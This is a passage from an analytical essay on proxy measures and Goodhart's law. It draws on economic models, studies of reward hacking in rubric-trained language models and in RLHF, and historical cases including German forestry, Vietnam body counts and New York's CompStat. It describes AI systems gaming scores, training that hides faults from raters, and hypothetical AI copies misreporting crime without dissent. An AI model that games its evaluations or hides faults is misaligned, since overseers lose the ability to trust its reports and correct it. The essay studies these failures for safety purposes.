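Helping Christiano's voter, Bob, decide whether to vote for Alice involves all four difficulties. Alice's policies may take years to work, and Bob's vote is one of millions. Nobody can observe what he would have decided with other advice, and people disagree about what a good society is. The repairs also interfere with each other. An experiment would have to give some voters worse advice and wait years, and pooling the results would require a common scale for outcomes that people value differently.

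As a narrower test, researchers could have an AI system advise people on questions whose answers the researchers already know, and count how many people end up right. The result would be useful evidence about the system, but someone would still have to judge whether the result applied to a question like Bob's.

### Value capture

In the cases so far, people still wanted the original good but lacked a way to see it. Nguyen describes people who came to want the measure instead. A relative of his went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore step counters. The friends wouldn't go to the opera, because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

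He calls this value capture. It happens when someone has rich or still-forming values, an institution or technology offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and the person lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. Value capture changes the goal itself, whereas under Goodhart's law people can keep the same goal. Law school administrators could have kept their old values while reluctantly pursuing a higher rank, because falling in the rankings meant fewer donations and applicants. But according to Espeland and Sauder, most prospective students seemed to care about the ranking itself. That finding comes from online discussions, whose participants may care more about rankings than other students do.

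People can use a number as a guide without value capture. Someone who wears a step counter for a few months, asks whether they feel any healthier, and takes it off if they don't is still deciding for themselves. Nguyen thinks a less obvious form of capture may be just as common as complete conversion. An academic may still sincerely say they care about truth but judge each of their articles by its citations. A survey of this academic's values would not detect the change.

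Value capture makes correction harder because fewer people complain. An administrator who resents the rankings can explain what the school has lost because of them. A captured student has no such complaint and, as Nguyen notes, may be wholehearted and full of energy. People who adopt a measure before they have formed values of their own have no earlier view to compare it with. Public discussion, Alexandrova's remedy for contested goods, also becomes less reliable, since people already captured by a measure will probably vote for it.

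People can sometimes still feel the loss. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people learn which values suit them partly from how life feels when they live by them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he was miserable trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale, but he enjoyed himself once he began looking for elegant climbs instead. A captured person can feel bored or tired in the same way, though they may blame themselves for not climbing hard enough. Nguyen also accepts that capture can be worthwhile despite the loss, since many people buy a step counter because they know it will make them walk more.

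### Objections to the premise

Jan Kulveit suggested in a comment on Christiano's post that values might combine measurable goals with a model of the world. For example, suppose a model predicts that a city would have 1,000 burglaries without new patrols, and it has 800 with them. By the model's estimate, the patrols prevented 200 burglaries, although nobody observed any of them being prevented. A good model could also forecast delayed effects and add up diffuse ones.

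But someone has to check the model, and small errors can matter a great deal. If the correct prediction was 900 burglaries, the patrols prevented only 100, so a forecast that was 11 percent too high doubled their apparent benefit. It is easy to check past forecasts of burglaries, but hard to check a forecast of how today's pupils will live in 2046. A model also doesn't settle how much freedom is worth giving up for safety. Perhaps it could learn how people weigh the two, but if measures have already shaped people's values, it would learn the resulting weights. Kulveit's suggestion seems right for many goods, including some on Christiano's list, but it doesn't solve the problem for goods where nobody can check the model in time or where people disagree about the weights.

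Another objection is that something can't be good if it never affects anyone's experience. This follows from hedonism, the view that well-being consists in pleasant rather than unpleasant experience. The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked in 1974 whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they wanted. Many people say they wouldn't, which suggests that they care about more than experience. But some may just dislike giving up the life they know.

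The argument about drift doesn't depend on who is right about the machine, because most hard-to-measure goods affect experience. A badly run pension fund makes people miserable twenty years later. A prevented burglary spares a family distress, though they never learn of it. The holidaymakers with the step counters may have missed an opera they would have loved. A hedonist can care about all of these effects and still have no way to measure them when it matters. Hedonism mainly excludes goods like knowing the truth for its own sake, when a false belief would feel just as good.

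Diffuse losses are more awkward for a hedonist. A thousand small changes may together make life feel much worse, even if no one can feel the effect of any single change and each one seems harmless. The hedonist can reply by comparing life before the first change with life after the last, but people living through a slow change find that comparison hard to make.

The objection is right that anyone who claims a society is losing something it can't measure should be able to say whose life goes worse and roughly when, or else explain why the loss matters even though nobody will feel it. Otherwise no evidence could count against the claim.

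## A simple model of correction with some goods unmeasured

Some important goods may be impossible to measure in time, but that doesn't mean neglecting them does much harm. A school that can't measure curiosity might still provide most of what parents want from it, or almost none. We can't determine which from a simple mathematical model, but we can use one to see which assumptions lead to each answer.

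### Paying for measured work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an employer who can't see how a worker divides their attention between tasks. The employer sees only a noisy result *x* and pays a wage of α*x* + β, where β is a fixed amount and α is the strength of the incentive. In the main version of the model, attention is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. If only one task affects *x* and α is above zero, the worker earns most by giving that task all of their attention.

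Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder working on someone's house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how careful the builder is or how helpful the builder's advice is. If the job is worthless when done without any care, they prove that the best contract of this form pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even though the homeowner values punctuality and can measure it. They think this helps explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a bonus for speed is less risky.

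The proof assumes that people do some work without extra pay. On a fixed fee, the builder works until more work would be unpleasant. The builder has no financial reason to prefer speed to care, and so is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The proof also depends on the tasks competing for attention. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-level thinking, rewarding test results would become more attractive.

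Employers can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or let the worker own whatever is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who let the restaurant decay would lose part of their investment, so the chain could safely offer a strong incentive to sell. This fits the theory well, though chains may have had other reasons for the difference.

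### One unit of effort, two goods

Suppose a school divides one unit of effort between maths, which its district tests, and curiosity, which nobody can test. Let *m* be the effort spent on maths, *c* the effort spent on curiosity, and √*m* + √*c* the total value the school produces. Because of the square roots, the first hour spent on either good adds more value than the hundredth. The district sees only the maths score, √*m*.

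| Effort on maths | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving from an even split to all maths raises the score by 41 percent and cuts total value by 29 percent. Most of that loss comes near the end. Going from 50 to 60 percent maths lowers total value by less than 1 percent, while going from 90 to 100 percent accounts for nearly two thirds of the whole loss. A school that keeps even a little time for curiosity therefore avoids much of the loss, but someone who looked for harm early in the shift would find almost none.

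In this model, correction helps, but less than it could. Suppose the school spends 60 percent of its effort on maths, 20 percent on curiosity and 20 percent on altering exam papers, which produces nothing of value. Total value is 1.22. The district discovers the cheating and stops it, and the school moves the freed effort to maths, because only maths raises an honest score. Total value rises to 1.34. Moving that effort to curiosity instead would have raised total value to 1.41, but would not have raised the school's score.

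How far a system moves down the table depends on how strongly the score drives it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea to AI, using a number λ between 0 and 1. At 0 a system behaves as its designers want, and at 1 it optimizes only for the score. Wang and Huang prove that for any value in between, unmeasured qualities get less effort than they should, or at best the right amount. If the score weights maths as the designers would, a λ of 0.5 puts 80 percent of the effort into maths and loses about 5 percent of total value. A λ of 0.9 puts 99 percent into maths and loses 23 percent. For AI, the nearest thing to the builder's fixed fee is probably optimizing less hard for the score and relying more on whatever good behaviour the system already has. Competing developers may find that hard.

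AI could also increase the total amount of effort. With ten units instead of one, all spent on maths, total value is √10, or 3.16, more than twice what the school achieved with an even split of one unit. People are much better off than before, though an even split of the ten units would have given them 4.47. Drift and rising prosperity can therefore occur together, and each is only weak evidence against the other.

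### Ten goods, and goods that people can't do without

A model with only two goods may overstate the problem, because leaving one unmeasured leaves out half of what matters. Suppose instead there are ten equally important goods, the district measures *k* of them, and the school divides its one unit of effort equally among those *k*. Each measured good then contributes √(1/*k*), so the total value is *k* × √(1/*k*) = √*k*. The most the school could achieve is √10.

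With nine goods measured, total value is 3, or 95 percent of the maximum. With five it is 71 percent, and with one it is 32 percent. This is the optimist's case in its simplest form. Each good that people learn to measure brings them closer to the maximum, and they can get most of that value without measuring everything.

The result depends on adding the goods together. In the pessimist's case, total value is instead the product of the goods, so leaving out just one brings the total to zero, however high the other nine are. Ten times as much effort doesn't change that. The United Nations multiplies the parts of its Human Development Index in a similar way, so that a country can't fully make up for terrible health with high income.

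Even when the goods are multiplied together, the result is disastrous only if one of them falls close to zero. Suppose there are ten goods and the total is the tenth root of their product, so that doubling every good doubles the total. If nine goods each get 11 percent of the effort and the tenth gets 1 percent, the total is still about 87 percent of the best possible. A pessimist therefore needs to argue both that some unmeasured good is necessary and that drift would remove nearly all of it.

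### Changing the target

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens over time when a person gives a machine a target that includes only some of the things the person values. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four amounts. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20.

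The designers tell the system to raise revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of targets. If diversity and well-being can't go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement, for a total of 14.1. It ends there because it can raise its score by moving any resources that still support diversity.

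In that case the damage has a limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the damage is unlimited, meaning the machine will eventually bring about something worse than any given outcome, if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typically true when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. The second is that something outside the target can fall far enough. Curiosity in the school example can only fall to zero, but a community can go from friendly to indifferent to violent.

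In the next version of the model, the person can intervene at regular intervals by changing the target or switching the machine off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the machine might destroy a great deal of something outside its target for a tiny gain in its score, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The model therefore also assumes that the machine wastes nothing and takes from one good only to increase another. The person should then target whichever goods would add the most value for the resources they use, and change the target as that list changes. If the machine moves slowly compared with the person's reactions, every step is an improvement.

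When the school spends 90 percent of its effort on maths, a little extra effort on curiosity is worth three times as much as the same effort on maths. The district should therefore tell the school to pursue curiosity for a while. Once the split is even, pursuing either one alone would make things worse, so the district should withdraw the instruction.

This is encouraging for correction, but the theorem assumes that the person can observe the whole state of the world before each change. It limits only how many goods they can put into the target. Arts lessons in England were quite close to this case, since teachers could see the neglect even though the school ratings left it out. But the theorem doesn't fit a good that nobody can observe in time. For example, a district that couldn't tell how curious its pupils were wouldn't know when to change the target or when to change it back.

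Many AI developers now train language models on rubrics, which are checklists for grading an answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this training made answers more complete by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but conciseness fell by 2.91 points, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. Overall quality fell by 1.02. Using a stronger model to apply the rubric during training roughly halved the fall in quality but didn't prevent it, because even a perfect grader scores only what the rubric covers. According to *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), the rubric score typically keeps rising while quality first improves and then declines, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

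Changing the rubric helps. *RARE* (2026) compared models that continued training from the same point, either with the old rubric or with one revised in light of the latest outputs. The revised rubric led to better scripts at all three points tested. But in both the rubric study and this one, the researchers had another way to judge quality, just as New York had a national exam to compare with its own.

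Without such a comparison, a long series of apparent improvements may not be real improvements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a chain of updates to an AI system in which each update raises the system's score on a limited test but lowers its true performance. An automatic reviewer using that test would approve every update. The construction proves that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

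Measuring every good isn't always enough either. Random error in a measure does little harm when normally distributed, like the luck in pupils' test scores. But according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme successes, higher scores near the top tend to mean worse results.

### Fixing problems and hiding them

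All of these models assume that correction either works or has no effect on what people can see. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that it can also hide problems. In his example, a software executive worried about errors pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and the developers stop their programs from reporting errors. Customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time, because nobody at the company sees the faults.

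Wentworth thinks the same happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. He expects the method to solve some problems in the short term. But people consistently overlook certain mistakes, and training on their ratings favours those mistakes, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

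He adds that people may not know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, build it, find that it works perfectly and publish the plans, without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. In the model, safety from misuse was one of the ten goods, but nobody had put it on the list, and more tests of the generator's power output would not have added it.

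Wentworth considers the objection that organizations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and humanity is still here. He replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century capabilities. That may be true of extinction, but it's a weaker answer for slower losses, where organizations' long record of getting by despite hidden problems is some evidence for the objection.

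A commenter replied that Wentworth was wrong to divide the possibilities into worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails. In the commenter's view, human feedback fixes some failures and hides others, and the outcome depends on whether it fixes enough of them. Wentworth answered that companies will anyway fix the faults their customers notice, so extra research on methods like human feedback would make the difference only in a narrow range of cases. The commenter thought that range was wider, partly because finding failures early can lead to better methods.

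The commenter is right that this is a matter of degree. Suppose a system has 100 visible faults, and feedback fixes 80 of them and hides the other 20. The system is now much better, but a dashboard showing zero faults makes it look better than it is. If people then give it five times as much work, and the hidden faults are as harmful as the others, the total harm is the same as it was at the start. So even a high rate of fixing may not reduce total harm if people decide how much to rely on a system by counting the faults they can see.

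*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) defends trial and error with the example of a pupil who gets a cookie for correct algebra answers. The pupil might be cheating or might have learned a few tricks, but a teacher can set harder questions, take away devices and ask for an essay on the principles. Each test the pupil passes is further evidence of real understanding. Still, the post gives a very careful project only about an 11 percent chance of reaching an AI system that fully accepts human correction this way.

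Wentworth replied in the comments that people who use something easy to measure as a proxy for something hard to measure are usually wrong about how the two are related. He allowed that some fields avoid this mistake, for example when enough customers can recognize a bad product. The algebra teacher seems to be another exception, since the teacher knows algebra and can tell a good essay from a bad one. Wentworth's objection is more worrying when the examiner understands the subject less well than the pupil.

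### Substitutes and new goods

Whether the optimist's sum or the pessimist's product is closer to the truth depends on how well goods can replace one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when people more readily accept extra of one good in place of another. It is 2 for the sum of square roots and 1 for the product. At 1 or below, no amount of the other goods can make up for losing one completely.

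There is some evidence on this elasticity for one important group of goods, the benefits of nature. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (2023) combines many studies of what people would pay for these benefits, and estimates an elasticity of 1.70 between them and things people buy, with a plausible range of 1.38 to 2.22. With ten equally important goods, leaving one out is as bad as losing 10 percent of all effort if the elasticity is 2, 14 percent if it is 1.70, and 24 percent if it is 1.38.

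These figures support the optimists only moderately, and for forests alone the range extends below 1. Estimates like these also mostly reflect small changes from what people have now. Someone who would accept slightly fewer trees for more money might not accept any sum to lose them all. Nobody has a comparable figure for curiosity or for control over one's own society.

The other question is how quickly the list of goods grows. Wang and Huang argue that when AI systems gain new tools, such as a web browser or access to a bank account, the list grows faster than anyone can keep up with. Testers need to check each tool and each pair of tools that might interact. If every pair matters, ten tools give 55 things to check and twenty give 210. A team that can check five things per tool would cover 91 percent of the list with ten tools but only 48 percent with twenty. Spending on evaluation would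 have to grow roughly with the square of the number of tools to keep up.

This probably overstates the problem, because most pairs of tools matter very little, and effort on a measured quality often improves an unmeasured one too. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap reduces the effect without removing it. They also argue that a single overall score can't solve the problem, because it gives the system only one number to optimize. That seems wrong as stated, since total value in the school example is also a single number, and a school that maximized it would divide its effort evenly. The score has to respond to every good, and no one knows how to build one that responds to goods they can't observe.

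Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check, because computing keeps getting cheaper while human time doesn't. But they also expect AI to turn many previously unmeasurable things into usable data. Both could happen together. For instance, AI tutors may make it easier to measure how well a pupil reasons, while creating a new good that nobody needed to measure before, the ability to work without the tutor.

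In the version with square roots, people get √(*k*/*n*) of the best possible value, where *n* is the number of goods and *k* is the number they measure. If they measure nine goods out of ten, they get 95 percent. If the list then grows to twenty and they learn to measure fifteen, their share falls to 87 percent, even though they measure more goods than before.

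## When states and armies managed by numbers

Governments used incomplete measures to make decisions long before AI systems existed, and a few of their projects ran long enough to show what happened to the valuable things those measures left out. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of failed state planning, is the best-known account. Its central idea is legibility, the degree to which administrators can see and count what they govern. Permanent surnames, land registers and standard weights all increased legibility, which let states tax and conscript people they had known very little about.

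Scott compares the process to the modern beehive. Harvesting honey from an old straw hive often meant destroying the colony, because the bees arranged their cells differently in every hive. A modern hive keeps the eggs below and the honey above, in frames the beekeeper can lift out and inspect. This is better for the beekeeper and probably for the bees, so legibility isn't bad in itself. It becomes dangerous when people rebuild something to make it easier to count and, in doing so, remove a part it needed.

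### A forest planted to be counted

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared that wood was running short and began counting what they had. In one early survey, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot in a line, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a matching nail in every tree, then counted the trees of each size by subtracting the nails left over from the number they had started with. Mathematicians then worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree contained. Scott describes how a forester could use the resulting tables to estimate the timber and revenue of a whole forest from an office.

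The tables covered only commercial wood. They left out the leaves that peasants fed to cattle, the bark they used for tanning and medicine, and the grazing under the trees. At first the tables were just an incomplete description of the forest, but foresters then began to plant forests that matched them. They cleared the undergrowth and dead wood, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows.

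Peasants felt the loss immediately, but by the state's own measures the results were excellent. Foresters had first planted Norway spruce to restore worn-out mixed woods, but it made so much money that few went back to mixed planting. Because a crop could take eighty years to mature, a forester who planted spruce at thirty would never see it felled, and the successor who felled it had good reason to plant more.

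The second crop grew worse than the first, which had apparently lived off nutrients that the old forest had built up. Without rotting wood, undergrowth and the animals that lived there, the soil didn't recover. A forester whom Scott quotes reckoned that the damage took about a century to show clearly, and that two or three generations of pure spruce cut production by 20 to 30 percent. Trees of one age and species were also more likely to fall together in a storm or be infested by the same insect.

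By the 1880s foresters were warning that single-species stands in Germany exhausted the soil and spread disease, and by the 1920s researchers had recorded the decline in spruce growth. After touring continental forests in 1921, the Swedish forest scientist Henrik Hesselman recommended mixing beech with conifers because beech leaves improved the soil. He wanted more timber and thought mixed forests were the rational way to get it. But many repairs left the spruce plantations as they were. Foresters put up nest boxes for birds that had lost their hollow trees, and schoolchildren tended ant colonies that foresters had raised and returned to the forest.

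Neglect of the soil eventually reduced the timber harvest, which everyone measured. This gives some support to the view that unmeasured losses are noticed in the end, but here it took a century. The peasants knew about their own losses from the start, but the foresters' tables didn't include them.

### What forest historians dispute

Historians have challenged Scott's account, starting with the wood shortage. In a review of Joachim Radkau's *Wood*, Jared Farmer (2013) reports Radkau's view that the "forest famine" was a crisis of institutions more than of ecology. Villagers already had user rights and wood courts to regulate the old forests, and the move to central control caused much of the conflict. In *Wood and Forestry in German History*, Radkau (1996) had treated the environmental meaning of the alarms about wood as an open question.

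The state also had less control over the forests than a quick reading of Scott suggests. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, point out that Germany's forests never had a central administration except under the Nazis and in Communist East Germany. According to Grewe (2011), foresters often could not enforce the new system until industrialization had begun. Scott himself says that nobody ever fully carried out the plan, because of fires and storms and because local people kept grazing animals and taking firewood.

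Modern forestry also had successes. Hölzl and Oosthoek describe a pattern in which forest cover in European countries shrank for a long time, then grew again after modern forestry arrived. Industrialization usually came at about the same time, so forestry may not explain all of the regrowth.

Scott's use of *Waldsterben*, or forest death, for the worst cases of decline is also rather misleading, because the word is best known from a panic in the 1980s about air pollution. The forests didn't collapse then either. Faszination Forschung's *Study Highlights Forest Growth Trends* (2014) describes research on German plots that foresters have monitored since 1870. *Tree growth on the fast track* reports that the growth in volume of spruce and beech stands has accelerated by 10 to 30 percent since 1960. Researchers still argue about the causes. Faster growth doesn't rule out soil damage, since a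 warmer climate or extra nitrogen could hide the effect. This makes it hard to say what a forest would have produced under different management.

These objections weaken the story that an all-powerful state killed its forests. They are weaker against the narrower claim that harvests looked excellent for decades while the soil deteriorated. Even if that claim is right, the loss was limited, because the second crop still yielded 70 to 80 percent as much as the first.

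Scott blames the worst disasters on what he calls high modernism, an extreme confidence that experts can use science to redesign nature and society. In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he argues that it is most dangerous when a state has unrestrained power and the people under it can't resist. He doesn't oppose all planning, and where those conditions don't hold, he thinks people should weigh the benefits of each intervention against its harms.

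### Body counts and hamlet grades

Scott's list of leading high modernists includes Robert McNamara, who ran Ford before he became US Secretary of Defense in 1961. In 1972 the pollster Daniel Yankelovich described what people now call the McNamara fallacy. People begin by measuring whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Next they disregard everything else or give it an arbitrary number. Then they assume that what they can't easily measure isn't important, and finally that it doesn't exist, a last step that Yankelovich called suicide.

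The Vietnam War had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so the US Army counted enemy dead. After a fight, a unit reported how many bodies it had found, often with a guess at those killed by shells and bombs, and headquarters added up the reports. High counts helped officers' careers. General William Westmoreland's strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and in April 1967 he told President Johnson that his forces were already doing so in most of South Vietnam.

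Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed the army generals who had commanded in Vietnam for *The War Managers* (1977). Of those who replied, 61 percent said units often inflated the body count, and only 2 percent thought kill ratios based on it were a valid measure of progress. In one operation in the Mekong Delta, from December 1968 to May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons, or about one weapon for every fifteen bodies. The army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the casualties were civilians. The weapons figure should have been a warning at the time, but the army still promoted the division's commander.

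It's harder to say how wrong the total body count was. The Pentagon recorded about 950,000 enemy dead between 1965 and 1974. In *America in Vietnam* (1978), the historian Guenter Lewy cut this by 30 percent for exaggeration, assumed that a third of the rest were civilians, and arrived at about 444,000 military dead. In 1995, however, the Vietnamese government put its side's military dead at 1.1 million over a longer period. If that figure is roughly right, the Pentagon's total may have been less inflated than its critics thought.

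An accurate body count wouldn't have made the strategy work. McNamara's own analysts found that the enemy started most of the fighting and so could largely control its losses by fighting less when they became too heavy. About 200,000 North Vietnamese men also reached military age each year. The analysts used numbers too, but to ask whether killing more soldiers would win the war. McNamara privately came to doubt the strategy well before he left office in 1968, so naming the fallacy after him is a little unfair.

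The Hamlet Evaluation System was more sophisticated. From 1967, American advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets every month on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development. The grades ran from A to E, with a separate category for hamlets under Viet Cong control. An adviser might cover about fifty hamlets. Advisers usually spoke little Vietnamese and depended heavily on local officials who wanted to report progress. At the end of 1967, the system classed about two thirds of the population as living in relatively secure places. The Tet Offensive, a wave of surprise attacks across South Vietnam, began a few weeks later, and the figure dropped to about 60 percent.

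The designers corrected some of the faults. In a later version, advisers answered fixed questions instead of awarding grades, and a computer in Saigon combined the answers using weights that the advisers didn't know. Keeping the weights secret probably made the grades harder to manipulate. Later researchers, including Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher, have found the data useful as an imperfect record of who controlled each area.

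But commanders also used the grades to help choose where to bomb. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets whose scores fell just above or just below the cutoffs where the computer rounded them to a different grade. The hamlets were otherwise much alike, but those with the worse grade were bombed more. The improved measure was good enough for the economists to find, almost fifty years later, that the bombing had increased Communist activity in those hamlets and weakened local government. One of the main uses of the grades had therefore made security worse.

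By the early 1970s the system rated the great majority of South Vietnam's population as secure. North Vietnam's regular army conquered the country in 1975 with tanks and artillery. The grades may have been fairly accurate about guerrillas in the villages, but they weren't designed to show whether South Vietnam could survive without American help.

### CompStat, the closest test

New York's police department is an unusually good test of Christiano's contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, because outsiders could check some of its figures. In 1994 the department introduced CompStat, a system of frequent crime statistics and regular meetings where senior officers questioned precinct commanders about their numbers. Commanders whose figures didn't improve could lose their posts.

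John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman set out the evidence of manipulation in *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012). In 2008 they surveyed retired officers ranked captain and above. Of the nearly 500 who replied, more than 100 said they knew of changes to crime reports that they considered unethical. Some described colleagues who looked up stolen goods on eBay to find a lower price, which could turn a serious theft into a minor one. Others described commanders who went to crime scenes and talked victims out of filing complaints. In a larger 2012 survey of retired officers of all ranks, about half of those who had retired since 2002 reported personal knowledge of manipulation.

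These surveys can't show how many reports officers changed. Several retired officers may describe the same incident, and those with a grievance may be more likely to reply. But other evidence also suggests that police misreported crime. A Brooklyn officer, Adrian Schoolcraft, secretly recorded his supervisors, and an internal inquiry confirmed that his precinct had mishandled crime reports. In 2013 an outside committee appointed by the police commissioner concluded that misclassification might have an "appreciable effect" on certain crime rates.

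In *The City That Became Safe* (2011), the criminologist Franklin Zimring checked whether the fall in crime was real. Police figures showed that the murder rate fell by 82 percent between 1990 and 2009, and the health department's separate homicide count matched them almost exactly. Police figures for car theft fell by 94 percent, and insurance claims, which car owners had no reason to stop making, fell about as steeply. Robbery figures fell by 84 percent, and killings during robberies also fell sharply.

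Zimring's check confirmed almost all of the reported fall in murder and car theft. He had less evidence for assault and minor theft, where officers have more freedom in how they classify an incident. His results fit badly with a claim Clarke repeated from a podcast, that crime had fallen by only about 40 percent, not the reported 80 percent. Manipulation was probably widespread but small compared with the decline.

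CompStat accounts for at most part of the decline. Crime in New York began to fall before CompStat began in 1994, and it fell in other American cities too, though only about half as far by Zimring's estimate. Policing may explain some of the difference, but the department was changing many things at once.

Zimring's check also measured crime, but CompStat's pressure affected more than crime. Officers had to show that they were active, and in 2011 they stopped people in the street 685,724 times. Nearly nine in ten stops ended without an arrest or a summons. Most of the people stopped were Black or Hispanic. The crime figures didn't measure the humiliation of an innocent teenager or a neighbourhood's trust in the police. In 2013 a federal judge, drawing on an analysis of 4.4 million stop records, ruled that the city's practice violated the Constitution. Between 2011 and 2017, recorded stops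 fell to about 12,000 a year and murders fell from 515 to 292, so most of the stops were apparently not needed to keep the murder rate down.

CompStat gives some support to both sides. The proxy stayed close to the good it stood for, despite years of pressure and a lot of cheating. But a neglected good suffered at the same time. People noticed and largely reversed the practice that harmed it, with the help of a court and a second set of records.

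### Counting that saved lives

Books about failed measures give a biased picture because they leave out the ones that worked. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, asks why Scott opened with German forests instead of England's agricultural revolution. English farmers experimented systematically to learn which crop rotations, fertilizers and mixtures of crops gave the best lasting yields. Like the German foresters, they pursued measurable output, but measurement helped them discover the value of crop diversity.

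Counting has greatly improved public health. During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, the doctor John Snow used official death records to compare households supplied by two water companies. The company that drew its water from the polluted part of the Thames had 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among its customers, and the other had 37. William Farr, the statistician whose office supplied the records, had believed that bad air spread cholera, and he had statistics linking deaths to low ground to support this. But he kept collecting data, which helped persuade him during the epidemic of 1866 that water was to blame.

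China's air pollution figures were less trustworthy, because local officials faced pressure to meet targets and had some control over the monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone and colleagues, studied the switch to automatic monitoring. Reported levels of one pollutant jumped by 35 percent when the new monitors took over, though the air had presumably not suddenly become dirtier. Online searches for masks and air filters also rose. China's fine-particle pollution then fell, and was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 2013, according to the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, which uses satellite data.

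### Who can contradict the figure

The successes seem to have depended more on whether someone outside the chain of command could contradict the figure than on having a perfect measure or no reason to cheat. New York's health department didn't answer to the police for its death records, and insurers would have lost money by ignoring stolen cars. In Vietnam, by contrast, the units that reported the body counts were also judged by them. Manheim recommends asking who can alter the data behind a metric and whether others could observe the manipulation.

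More accurate body counts would not have shown what the counts left out. To find out what a measure omits, administrators also need local knowledge. Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for practical skill that people learn by doing something under changing conditions, like sailing or farming a particular slope. Such knowledge is hard to write down, so reports tend to omit it. In Scott's account of Tanzania in the 1970s, as DeLong summarizes it, President Julius Nyerere's government moved some five million people into planned villages. Farmers ended up on poor or unfamiliar soil, far from fields they needed to guard against pests. The farmers could have told the planners this, but the planners believed that only planners had useful knowledge.

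People also need some power to refuse. Tanzanian farmers fled, smuggled goods and stalled, which made the policy less destructive. New Yorkers could go to court. German peasants could take firewood illegally, but they couldn't make the forester plant oaks. Officials and companies can also use refusal to block useful measures, but it gives administrators information they haven't thought to ask for.

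The German soil fits none of this very well. It couldn't refuse anything, and for a long time nobody knew enough to measure what it was losing. The foresters who warned early had to persuade others to give up a profitable crop because of a harm that wasn't yet obvious in the harvest. This is probably the historical case closest to the one pessimists about AI have in mind.

### From police captains to AI systems

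These precedents all involve human organizations, and Clarke gives two reasons why AI systems could be worse. Human institutions have checks and balances and people with common sense, while an AI system that pursues an easily measured goal may have neither. People can also usually work out what is happening inside an institution, so anyone who tampers with its figures risks being caught, as happened with CompStat.

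Rohin Shah replied that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains. If AI replaced individual workers, an organization might stay about as understandable as it is now, especially if the systems communicated in ordinary language. Shah agreed that a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand. Another commenter, Ofer, doubted the comparison with brains, arguing that people can more easily learn why an editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, partly because they can ask the editor.

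The way CompStat's manipulation came to light supports Clarke's worry. Eterno and Silverman surveyed retired captains, who could speak anonymously, and Schoolcraft objected while still in the job. A police force staffed by copies of one AI system might have no dissenters, because if one copy saw nothing wrong with downgrading a theft, the others would probably agree. It would also have no retirees to survey. If the system also wrote the crime reports, investigators would have fewer independent records to compare.

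Developers can come close to giving an AI system the same case a thousand times, changing only the pressure on it to see when its report changes, which a city can't do with a police captain and a burglary. They can also keep a record of everything the system writes. Such tests could catch misreporting like the downgraded thefts much sooner than a survey of pensioners could. They work best where the testers already know the right answer, as they would for a staged burglary, and are less suited to a problem like a neighbourhood's gradual loss of trust in its police, which would be much harder to stage.

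## AI systems that look better than they are

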